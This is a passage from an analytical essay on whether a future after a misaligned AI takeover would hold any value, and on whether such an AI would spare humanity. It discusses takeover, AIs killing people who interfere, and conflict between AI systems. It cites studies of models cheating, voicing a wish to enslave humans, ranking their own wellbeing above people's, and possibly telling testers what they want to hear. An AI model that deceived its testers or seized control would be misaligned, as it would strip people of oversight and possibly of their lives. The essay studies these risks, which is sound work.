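Soares puts the odds that many, rather than few, advanced evolved alien species are sentient at 1:2 or 1:3, a probability of 33% or 25%. Those odds assume that his models contain no huge mistake, and he thinks there is about a one-in-four chance that they do. If we split that quarter evenly between the two possibilities, the overall probability is between 31% and 38%. He is far more confident about AI, and guesses with 90% probability that almost no random superintelligences would be conscious. If consciousness turned out to be a very common accident, he could see misaligned AI producing good outcomes more often.

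Soares does not think a civilization is worthless just because it lacks consciousness. He guesses that the most common aliens are unconscious "brethren", whose strange history and culture humans might still be glad to have in the universe. An unconscious AI civilization could in principle be similar. To conclude that misaligned AI would leave almost nothing of value, Soares therefore needs to show both that no one would consciously experience what it creates and that its creations would be dull.

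### What a near miss is worth

Yudkowsky's fragility-of-value thesis is that even if developers get an AI's goals nearly right, the resulting future may be worth almost nothing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who later joined the AI company Anthropic, examines the thesis in an essay on whose values should steer the future.

Each of Yudkowsky's examples leaves out one human value. Without boredom, minds might replay a single perfect experience forever. Without a concern for contact with reality, people might spend their lives in machines that feed them illusions. Without a concern for consciousness, the future might be full of flourishing that nobody experiences. The researcher Katja Grace has pointed out that these are rather specific ways of being slightly wrong. At times Yudkowsky seems to claim more, saying that random changes to an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness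 would quickly destroy the value of the result.

The closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has found is "extremal Goodhart". Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize for it. Let *U* be the true value of a future and *V* a slightly wrong measure of it. In familiar situations, futures that score well on *V* also tend to score well on *U*. A superintelligence searches a far larger set of possibilities, where *V* and *U* may be completely unrelated. We could then infer nothing about a future's *U* from its having the highest possible *V*, so we should expect that future to be as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is worth about nothing.

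The conclusion depends on the correlation disappearing, because even a weak one would preserve a lot of value. Suppose *U* and *V* were jointly normal with a correlation of only 0.1. A future 100 standard deviations above the mean on *V* would then, on average, be 10 standard deviations above the mean on *U*. That future would be far short of the best, but it would not be worthless. Carlsmith therefore says that the argument isn't airtight and that its defenders need to explain when and why the correlation breaks down.

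A combination lock illustrates the thesis, since it stays shut even when nine of its ten digits are correct. But the analogy is little help in judging how hard the right combination is to find. *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight. Natural selection also produced wings more than once. So the narrowness of the target does not by itself show that developers will miss it. Once they have missed, though, this argument offers no reassurance, because a misaligned AI is by definition aiming at something else.

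If value is fragile, futures are close to all-or-nothing, a view that Forethought rejects. According to *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), if that view were true, people who care about the long term would be justified in working only on existential risk, the risk of permanently losing humanity's potential.

Carlsmith mainly worries that the fragility argument would also condemn many humans' values. Some of his friends would be happy with endless repetition or with experience machines. If they still felt that way on reflection, Yudkowsky would have to regard them as paperclip maximizers. Two hedonists with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure would have to see each other the same way. The usual answer is that humans would converge if they reflected, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical claim that nobody has yet defended. He thinks a great many humans would do far better than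 a paperclip maximizer. If so, a future can be valuable despite some differences in values, and the question is whether this holds for the differences between humans and AI.

### Could the result be worse than nothing?

One commenter on Soares's essay gave misaligned AI a 30% chance of leading to Weak Dystopia, a 60% chance of Unconscious Meh, and a 10% chance of Conscious Meh. Before adjusting for other people's opinions, the commenter would have split the odds about evenly between Weak Dystopia and Unconscious Meh. The commenter argued that developers often train AI to predict humans, or to do something else that involves human concerns without matching human values, and that strong optimization for such a goal could create a great many minds living in conditions nobody would choose.

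The reply was that an AI can predict humans without caring about them. A superintelligent paperclip maximizer, for example, would predict people extremely well. Even if the training influenced the AI's goals, far more unconscious arrangements of matter than conscious ones bear some relation to what the AI learned. Creating a whole conscious mind is a complicated goal, and many of its details would have to come out right.

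The distinction between ability and goal is sound, but the counting argument is less persuasive. Training doesn't draw goals at random from all possible goals, and it may favour goals about people if the AI already has detailed concepts of them. The disagreement matters because Soares gives dystopias almost no probability under misaligned AI. If Weak Dystopia had a 30% chance instead, the average outcome could easily be worse than an empty universe.

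### Would humans use the universe better?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argued in 2024 that unaligned AI might do about as well as aligned AI by the standard of total utilitarianism, the view that the best future has the largest sum of wellbeing. He accepts that alignment would be very good for people alive today, but doubts that the same holds for the far larger number of minds that could exist later.

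Barnett does not think consciousness is rare. Many people believe octopuses are conscious, and their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive animal that lived more than 530 million years ago. If that is right, consciousness evolved at least twice. Leading theories also explain consciousness by kinds of information processing that machines could do. An AI might therefore take conscious satisfaction in making paperclips, much as a person takes satisfaction in owning a luxury watch. The octopus example counts against the idea that consciousness arose only once, but octopuses also evolved, and Soares already expects evolved minds to be conscious more often than trained ones.

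Barnett also doubts that humans would try to fill the universe with happy minds, because few people are utilitarians and most want comfort and wealth for themselves and their families. He thinks whether the AIs working for them were conscious would depend mainly on which kind was cheaper to run, and that much the same would be true if AIs were in charge. *No Easy Eutopia* partly supports him. It concludes that the future could fall far short of its potential even if everyone alive today got most of what they wanted for themselves.

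A critic who works on AI safety replied that most of the value would come from people deliberately trying to create it. Some humans will reflect for a very long time, with much better advice than anyone has now. If they had 10% of the resources and people who compete for status had the other 90%, the status-seekers might spend their money on land on Earth or the best-looking stars, and the altruists could then buy most of the computing power cheaply. Barnett answered that happiness counts just as much when it comes from selfish motives, and that unaligned AIs might be far more numerous than humans. The critic thought both points were negligible compared with computation devoted to creating good lives. Even two parties aiming at good experiences might differ a hundredfold in how much good they got from the same computer.

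Another participant proposed a toy model with a million value systems, all built from human moral concepts. Humans hold a random selection that is certain to include one's own values, and unaligned AIs hold another random selection. If each group holds a thousand value systems and divides its resources equally among them, one's own values receive a thousandth of the resources in the human future and, on average, a millionth in the AI future. This thousandfold advantage depends on the fragility thesis, since it assumes that all the other value systems produce nothing of worth by one's own standard. If similar values produce partly similar goods, the human advantage is smaller.

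Barnett's comparison also involves AI that serves the preferences people have now, while Soares's aligned AI serves what they would want on reflection. Even if Barnett is right that AI serving present preferences would waste most of the universe, that would not weaken the case for Soares's aligned AI.

### The values of current models

Carlsmith returned to the subject in a December 2025 talk, examining the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI will have strange, alien drives. He pointed out a weakness in the comparison with evolution. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not make them care about it directly. But language models learn concepts such as goodness from enormous amounts of human text, and training could attach their motives to those concepts. He still found alien motives plausible. In one OpenAI transcript, a model deciding whether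 to cheat filled its reasoning with repeated, nearly meaningless phrases about illusions and marinade.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues measured language models' preferences by repeatedly asking them which of two states of the world they would rather see. They then fitted a single scale of value to each model's answers. The fit was better for more capable models. The scales also included preferences that no developer would have chosen. GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer systems have since overtaken, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives and put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

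Evidence from conversations with users is more reassuring. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude expressed more than 3,300 distinct values across about 308,000 conversations, and that the most common were ordinary ones such as helpfulness and transparency. But a small amount of further training can change a model's character. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time on a chosen set of questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the training examples presented the flawed code as material for a security class.

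None of these models looks like a squiggle maximizer. Their good and bad values both concern things that people care about, which supports what Carlsmith and Barnett say about human concepts. This also makes near misses the more relevant danger, including the kind of dystopia that worried the commenter.

The tests are weak evidence of what a superintelligence would do, because they all used situations that humans could describe and judge. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the familiar stations and then split towards opposite ends of the map. A model's answers about ordinary cases may therefore reveal little about how it would judge unfamiliar ones. Later training for difficult tasks could also change its goals, and a capable model might tell its testers what they want to hear. The tests also don't show whether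 the model experiences anything.

Carlsmith's talk also questioned whether an AI's values need to be safe under unlimited optimization. Image classifiers make strange mistakes on specially designed pictures but still work well on most new ones. Similarly, an AI with odd motives might behave acceptably in every situation it meets. Developers are mostly trying to build assistants that follow instructions and accept correction, and he knows of no argument that their willingness to do so is as fragile as value is supposed to be. If he is right, humans may be able to keep control of an imperfect AI. That would make the future Soares scores, in which such an AI has taken permanent control, less likely, but it wouldn't make that future any better.

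An audience member objected that an AI which searches hard for the best option will tend to find the strange cases where small differences in values matter most. Carlsmith agreed that this was concerning. He hopes researchers can learn to predict it by training models in one way, testing them in very different but safe situations, and studying what carries over. He added that this method fails if a model is deliberately misleading its testers, so they would first have to rule that out some other way.

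## Christiano on the worth of unaligned AI and its kindness to humans

An AI that takes over without sharing human goals could still turn out less badly than Soares expects. It might do something worthwhile with the stars, or it might leave the people already alive enough resources to live well. Either could happen without the other. An AI could kill everyone and then build a worthwhile civilization, or it could keep eight billion people in comfort and turn every other galaxy into something worthless.

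Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI in 2018, is more hopeful than Soares about both possibilities. His 2018 post *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, written four years before Soares's essay, discusses the use of the stars. He discussed human survival in 2023, in comments under Soares's posts.

### Which AIs would make good successors

Christiano uses "aligned" more narrowly than Soares does. In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described alignment as the problem of building AI systems that are trying to do what people want them to do. If an AI buys apples because it thinks its owner likes them, but the owner prefers oranges, Christiano still calls the AI aligned because it was trying to do what the owner wanted. An unaligned AI is trying to do something else, which could be excellent.

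Christiano calls an AI a "good successor" if he would rather hand it the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If an aligned future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, a good successor must be worth at least 0.9, or slightly more if aliens would make good use of the space humanity left behind. When he forced himself to guess, Christiano said that the worth of unaligned AI's own aims might make up for 25% of the expected value humanity loses by failing to align it. He added that with more thought, his estimate could fall to zero or rise above 90%. Soares gives misaligned AI almost no chance of producing a future that is Pretty Good or better, so their best guesses are far apart, though the low end of Christiano's range is close to Soares's view.

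Christiano is wary of the common optimism of people who expect to be proud of AI successors, often because they think of them as children. He finds it just as accurate to think of them as corporations, such as an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximizing profit. He also separates whether an AI deserves compassion from whether its preferences are good. A conscious AI might suffer, and people should then treat it well, but they need not welcome whatever it chooses to do. He worries that companies will soon be able to make AI so good at seeming sympathetic that anyone who doubts it looks like a moral monster. He sees the opposite danger too, because humans can be terrible to creatures that deserve sympathy.

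He also doesn't expect good side effects to make up for an AI's bad preferences. If an AI wants to make objects that happen to have pleasant experiences, he thinks the value would still be too small to matter, because nobody is optimizing for it. Barnett disagrees, and in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* he attributes much of the pessimism about such futures to the stereotype of the paperclip maximizer.

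Christiano's positive case begins with the golden rule. He wants to help people who can offer him nothing, largely because he would want the same in their place, and he feels similarly about aliens. He takes this reasoning to an extreme with a plan he calls insane. A civilization simulates a planet like Earth, restarting until evolution produces intelligent life. When the simulated people are slightly less advanced than their creators, they are shown the real world and given control of it. They would be safer than their creators because they run on computers, perhaps a thousand times faster. Ecological collapse would not kill them, and they would not think much more slowly than any AI they built. If every civilization did this, they would all swap worlds, and none would have to accept the 10% risk of extinction.

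The obvious flaw is that selfish civilizations would keep their own world and take another as well. In Christiano's proposal, the creators therefore test the simulated people first and release them only if they would make the same offer to someone else. If one civilization in ten passes, the search takes ten times as much effort. He thinks this test should persuade even people who consider only what their actions cause, because they cannot tell whether they are running the test or taking it, and if they are taking it, they will be released only if they are generous.

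Commenters found problems with the test. The creators need a civilization that won't hand control to just anyone, so it must check its own successor, which must check its successor in turn. The creators also cannot run the whole process and watch, because a simulated civilization has less computing power than its creators, and control could pass only to smaller and smaller civilizations. Christiano replied that the creators could show the simulated people a mock-up of their experiment's results, which takes little more computing power than simulating the people who look at it. That largely solves the computing problem, but it is less clear that humans could predict how an alien society would behave, and one commenter thought this might be as hard as alignment.

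Passing the test shows that a civilization cooperates, but not that it would do anything good with this universe. One reader therefore distinguished directly good successors, whose actions here we would value, from indirectly good ones, to whom handing over control means that civilizations like ours receive control elsewhere. Christiano leaned slightly towards the indirect kind. Soares's seven outcomes cover only the reachable universe, so he could rate a future as Meh even if Christiano considers it a good bargain. Judged only by what it does here, an evolved civilization resembles Soares's random aliens. If Meh futures are worth little, the aliens average at most about 46% of the maximum under his odds, roughly half of what Christiano's definition requires.

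Another reader objected that an AI worth handing the universe to is already aligned. The reader argued that people would trust a simulated civilization only because they expected its values to be roughly like theirs, and that how it came to have those values makes no difference. The reply was that Christiano calls an AI aligned only if it is trying to do what humans want, which the successor isn't, even if they would like the result. The objector agreed that this cleared up the confusion, but maintained that an AI's moral worth depends on what it does. That is right, and Christiano's definition remains useful because people can change their minds about what is good after building an AI that tries to help them, but not after handing over to a successor.

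For this reason, Christiano would still much prefer to build aligned AI. He suggests building a good successor as a plausible Plan B if alignment proves too difficult.

### A trillionth part of kindness

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, a 2023 post, Soares argued that an AI with no concern for humans would destroy them even though the rest of the universe has far more resources. It could use the biosphere as well as the Sun, and enclosing the Sun would freeze Earth. Humans might also build a rival superintelligence if it left them alone.

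Christiano replied that these gains are tiny. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion, mainly because keeping Earth habitable would delay its expansion by about a month. The size of that estimate seems right, because if a 500-year delay loses a few millionths of the reachable volume, a month's delay loses about a billionth. Even a faint preference for or against humans could outweigh such a small difference in resources.

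Christiano developed the point in the comments on another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, which argues that concern for all kinds of minds is part of the human inheritance and that an AI will not acquire it just by being intelligent. Soares was thinking of people such as Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), who would welcome AI successors. Christiano thought Soares misunderstood them. He said Sutton agrees that, other things being equal, digital copies of humans would be better successors, but is horrified by the alternative he foresees, a society that keeps AIs as slaves.

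Christiano accepts the post's main claim. He disputes the suggestion that an AI would care so little about existing people that it would rather have their atoms. He uses "kindness" to mean the share of its resources that an agent would spend on helping existing weak agents get what they want. He thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth on this. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people would pay more than that to treat fictional characters well.

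Christiano expects a little kindness from AI mainly because its preferences will probably be messy. Suppose an AI has a thousand independent drives of equal strength, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being kind. The chance that at least one is kind is 63%, and that drive would get a thousandth of the AI's resources, a billion times more than a trillionth. But if the drives came from the same few causes, they would tend to be kind or unkind together, and the chance that any is kind could stay near one in a thousand. Christiano also expects training to leave such a small kind drive in place, because an AI that gives up a trillionth of its resources performs practically as well as one that doesn't.

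Humans are the only smart minds so far whose kindness anyone can check, and it may be a mistake to generalize from them, as it would be to expect AI to love art because humans do. Christiano answers that every species that builds AI will wonder whether the AI will be kind to it, so the question doesn't arise from human peculiarities.

Yudkowsky lists about ten accidents behind human kindness, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict other people, and concludes that kindness is unlikely to arise again. Christiano instead argues that if many separate factors each add some kindness, other minds will probably have factors of their own. For example, developers train AI to imitate humans and to appear kind. He concedes that AI training continues as the system gets smarter, whereas evolution mostly shaped humans while they were "dumb", and that enough training will remove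 kindness if it is a serious handicap. He could accept a probability of kindness of 50% or somewhat lower, but not one near zero.

Soares renames the quantity "pseudokindness" and objects that it is underdefined. An AI might spend its trillionth on granting wishes, and only the most careful people might word theirs well enough to survive. It might satisfy the preferences people state, the ones their behaviour reveals, or the ones they would have after long reflection. To satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. Soares grants that a trillionth spent in precisely the right way would give people now alive a decent chance of an enjoyable future, but he thinks most ways of caring about weak agents would leave humans dead.

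He also doubts that humans themselves are pseudokind. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but not if he could instead spend it on helping them develop until they learned the meaning of friendship. A low price is therefore limited protection, because someone with a better use available for even a tiny budget will spend it on that instead.

Christiano replied that if ordinary people tried to help some creatures and the creatures hated it, they would try something else. This argument is persuasive about killing, since an AI doesn't need to know anyone's ideal wishes to learn that people want to live. It is less persuasive about slower harms, because people might agree to each of a long series of changes and end up as something they would have dreaded at the start. Soares moved a little towards thinking that an AI would keep people and warp them, and granted that Christiano's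 argument supported at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of this.

Another participant doubted that a superintelligence would still be kind to existing beings after reflection. Modern people no longer ask what they owe to the spirits that make plants grow, and an AI might come to care about some improved version of humans instead of the actual ones. One reply was that an AI with any kindness would steer its development away from results it found horrifying, but this assumes it could predict where reflection would lead.

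### The chance of death after a takeover

Christiano estimates about a 50% chance that billions of people die if AI takes over. He sometimes gives the same figure for everyone dying, which is a stronger claim. Another commenter first estimated a 50% chance that a misaligned takeover kills more than 99% of people and, if it does, a two-thirds chance that it kills everyone, or 33% overall. The commenter later lowered the 50% to perhaps 20%.

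Christiano thinks an AI's indifference is less likely to kill people than several other causes. He thinks the most likely cause is conflict between powerful AI systems, because moving a few days faster could decide which system gets most of the resources, even though it barely changes the total available. A weak AI might also kill many people during the takeover, either to carry out a threat or because it had no other way to stop them from interfering. Or an AI might want something incompatible with human life, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre. Soares doubts that there would be long fights over resources, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly.

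Christiano gives more weight to bargains than to kindness as a reason for hope. Humans who succeeded in aligning their AI could simulate other AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward those that behave kindly. An AI that really had won might then spare its humans in case it was in such a simulation. Soares says that a related theory, about cooperation between distant agents who reason alike, has always looked like mumbo-jumbo to him.

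One critic worried that this discussion would falsely reassure people, who might picture a 50% chance of death and a 50% chance of a small utopia, and prefer that to halting AI and dying of old age. The critic argued that an AI with a trillionth of its motivation devoted to kindness might also have a trillionth devoted to enjoying power over others or the suffering of its enemies. The critic thought death might be preferable to what such an AI did with humanity.

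Christiano replied that his 50% estimate already included deaths caused by hostile preferences, that he had mentioned the loss of control over the future, and that AI training gives much less reason for spite than evolution did. The last point is weaker than it looks, because his case for kindness relies on traits too small for selection to remove, and a trillionth part of spite would also be that small. But developers do train AI to seem kind, which favours kindness to some unknown degree.

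### What a trillionth would buy

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a 2025 post, cites a 2013 paper by Armstrong and Sandberg for its figure of about 4 billion reachable galaxies. If the average galaxy has 100 billion stars, that makes 4 × 10²⁰ stars. A trillionth of them is 400 million, or one star for every 20 people in a population of eight billion. If the average galaxy has only a billion stars, a trillionth is 4 million, or one star for every 2,000 people.

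People with that much could live far better and longer than anyone does today. The AI would have the other 99.9999999999% of the reachable universe. If it made nothing of value there, and value grows in proportion to resources, the future would achieve about a trillionth of its potential. Soares's threshold for a Pretty Good future is a whole reachable universe of fairly happy lives. The human share would fall short of that unless life around each of the humans' stars were worth a trillion times as much as ordinary happy life. The future would therefore count as Meh, probably Conscious Meh, even though the people in it lived well. Someone who thinks that extra good lives add less and less value could rate it much higher.

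Soares has spent little time on whether people would survive because it matters little to him compared with what happens to the galaxies. He does not rule out a small human future on an asteroid turned into a computer, or in an alien zoo. A commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed, so warnings of near-certain death should be accurate, just as climate activists should not say that missing an emissions target will kill everyone. Soares answered that his post only explained what a completely indifferent AI would do. That is a fair description of the post, but the commenter is right that survival needs its own estimate, which can't be inferred from a low value for the whole future.

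### Sunlight and permanent disempowerment

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argues against the claim that AI will leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is large. A superintelligence that enclosed the Sun could leave a gap for Earth by giving up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault's wealth gives him no reason to agree. Trade doesn't solve the problem either, because a superintelligence could probably produce more with the sunlight than humans could. If an AI did want to keep people alive, Yudkowsky says, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, since human bodies run on only about 800 gigawatts in total.

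Readers pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, and that humans would only be asking to keep what they already have. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that Arnault chooses his own causes, and that nothing makes humanity special among the causes a superintelligence might choose. Other readers wanted Yudkowsky to answer Christiano, whose argument starts from an AI's slight concern for humans, which the Arnault example leaves out.

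Yudkowsky's number does show that how much a trillionth could do for humans depends on the total it is taken from. If an AI controlled only the Sun, a trillionth of its current energy output would be about 380,000 gigawatts. That is too little to light Earth, which takes about 450 times as much, but the AI could use it to power compact habitats. It could also store people's minds and revive them when it had more resources. Christiano's view in 2023 was similar. He thought storage was an important possibility at a trillionth, but that at a billionth humans would not have to die at all.

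*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats humans surviving on a small share of resources as the likely result of current AI development. The post argues that farm animals suffer because people extract something from them, whereas a mature superintelligence would have no use for humans and so would lack that reason to mistreat them. Once it had set aside some resources for people, giving them a good life within those limits would take little more. The AI would still have to care about humans slightly, and the post suggests that training on human text might be enough to make it do so. Humans, similarly, probably wouldn't let a civilization of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were easy and safe.

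In the comments, the author guessed a 20% chance of extinction, a 2% chance that humanity gets a significant part of the universe, and a 1% chance of outcomes that warp humanity against its wishes. That leaves about 77% for permanent disempowerment. The author considers this a severe loss because no human could ever grow to match the AIs in charge. The author would rather delay AI, even for a thousand years, than settle for that outcome.

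One commenter thought the balance was fragile, because an AI with slightly less concern for humans would let them go extinct, while slightly more concern would lead it to give them real power. Another doubted that AI trained on human data would do better than humans have done with indigenous peoples and endangered species. The author conceded that the small amount of resources needed to spare humans helps only up to a point, and that a superintelligence sufficiently reluctant to use resources on humans might not even preserve the people alive today. It could restart humanity later, when that was more convenient, from genetic data and Internet archives.
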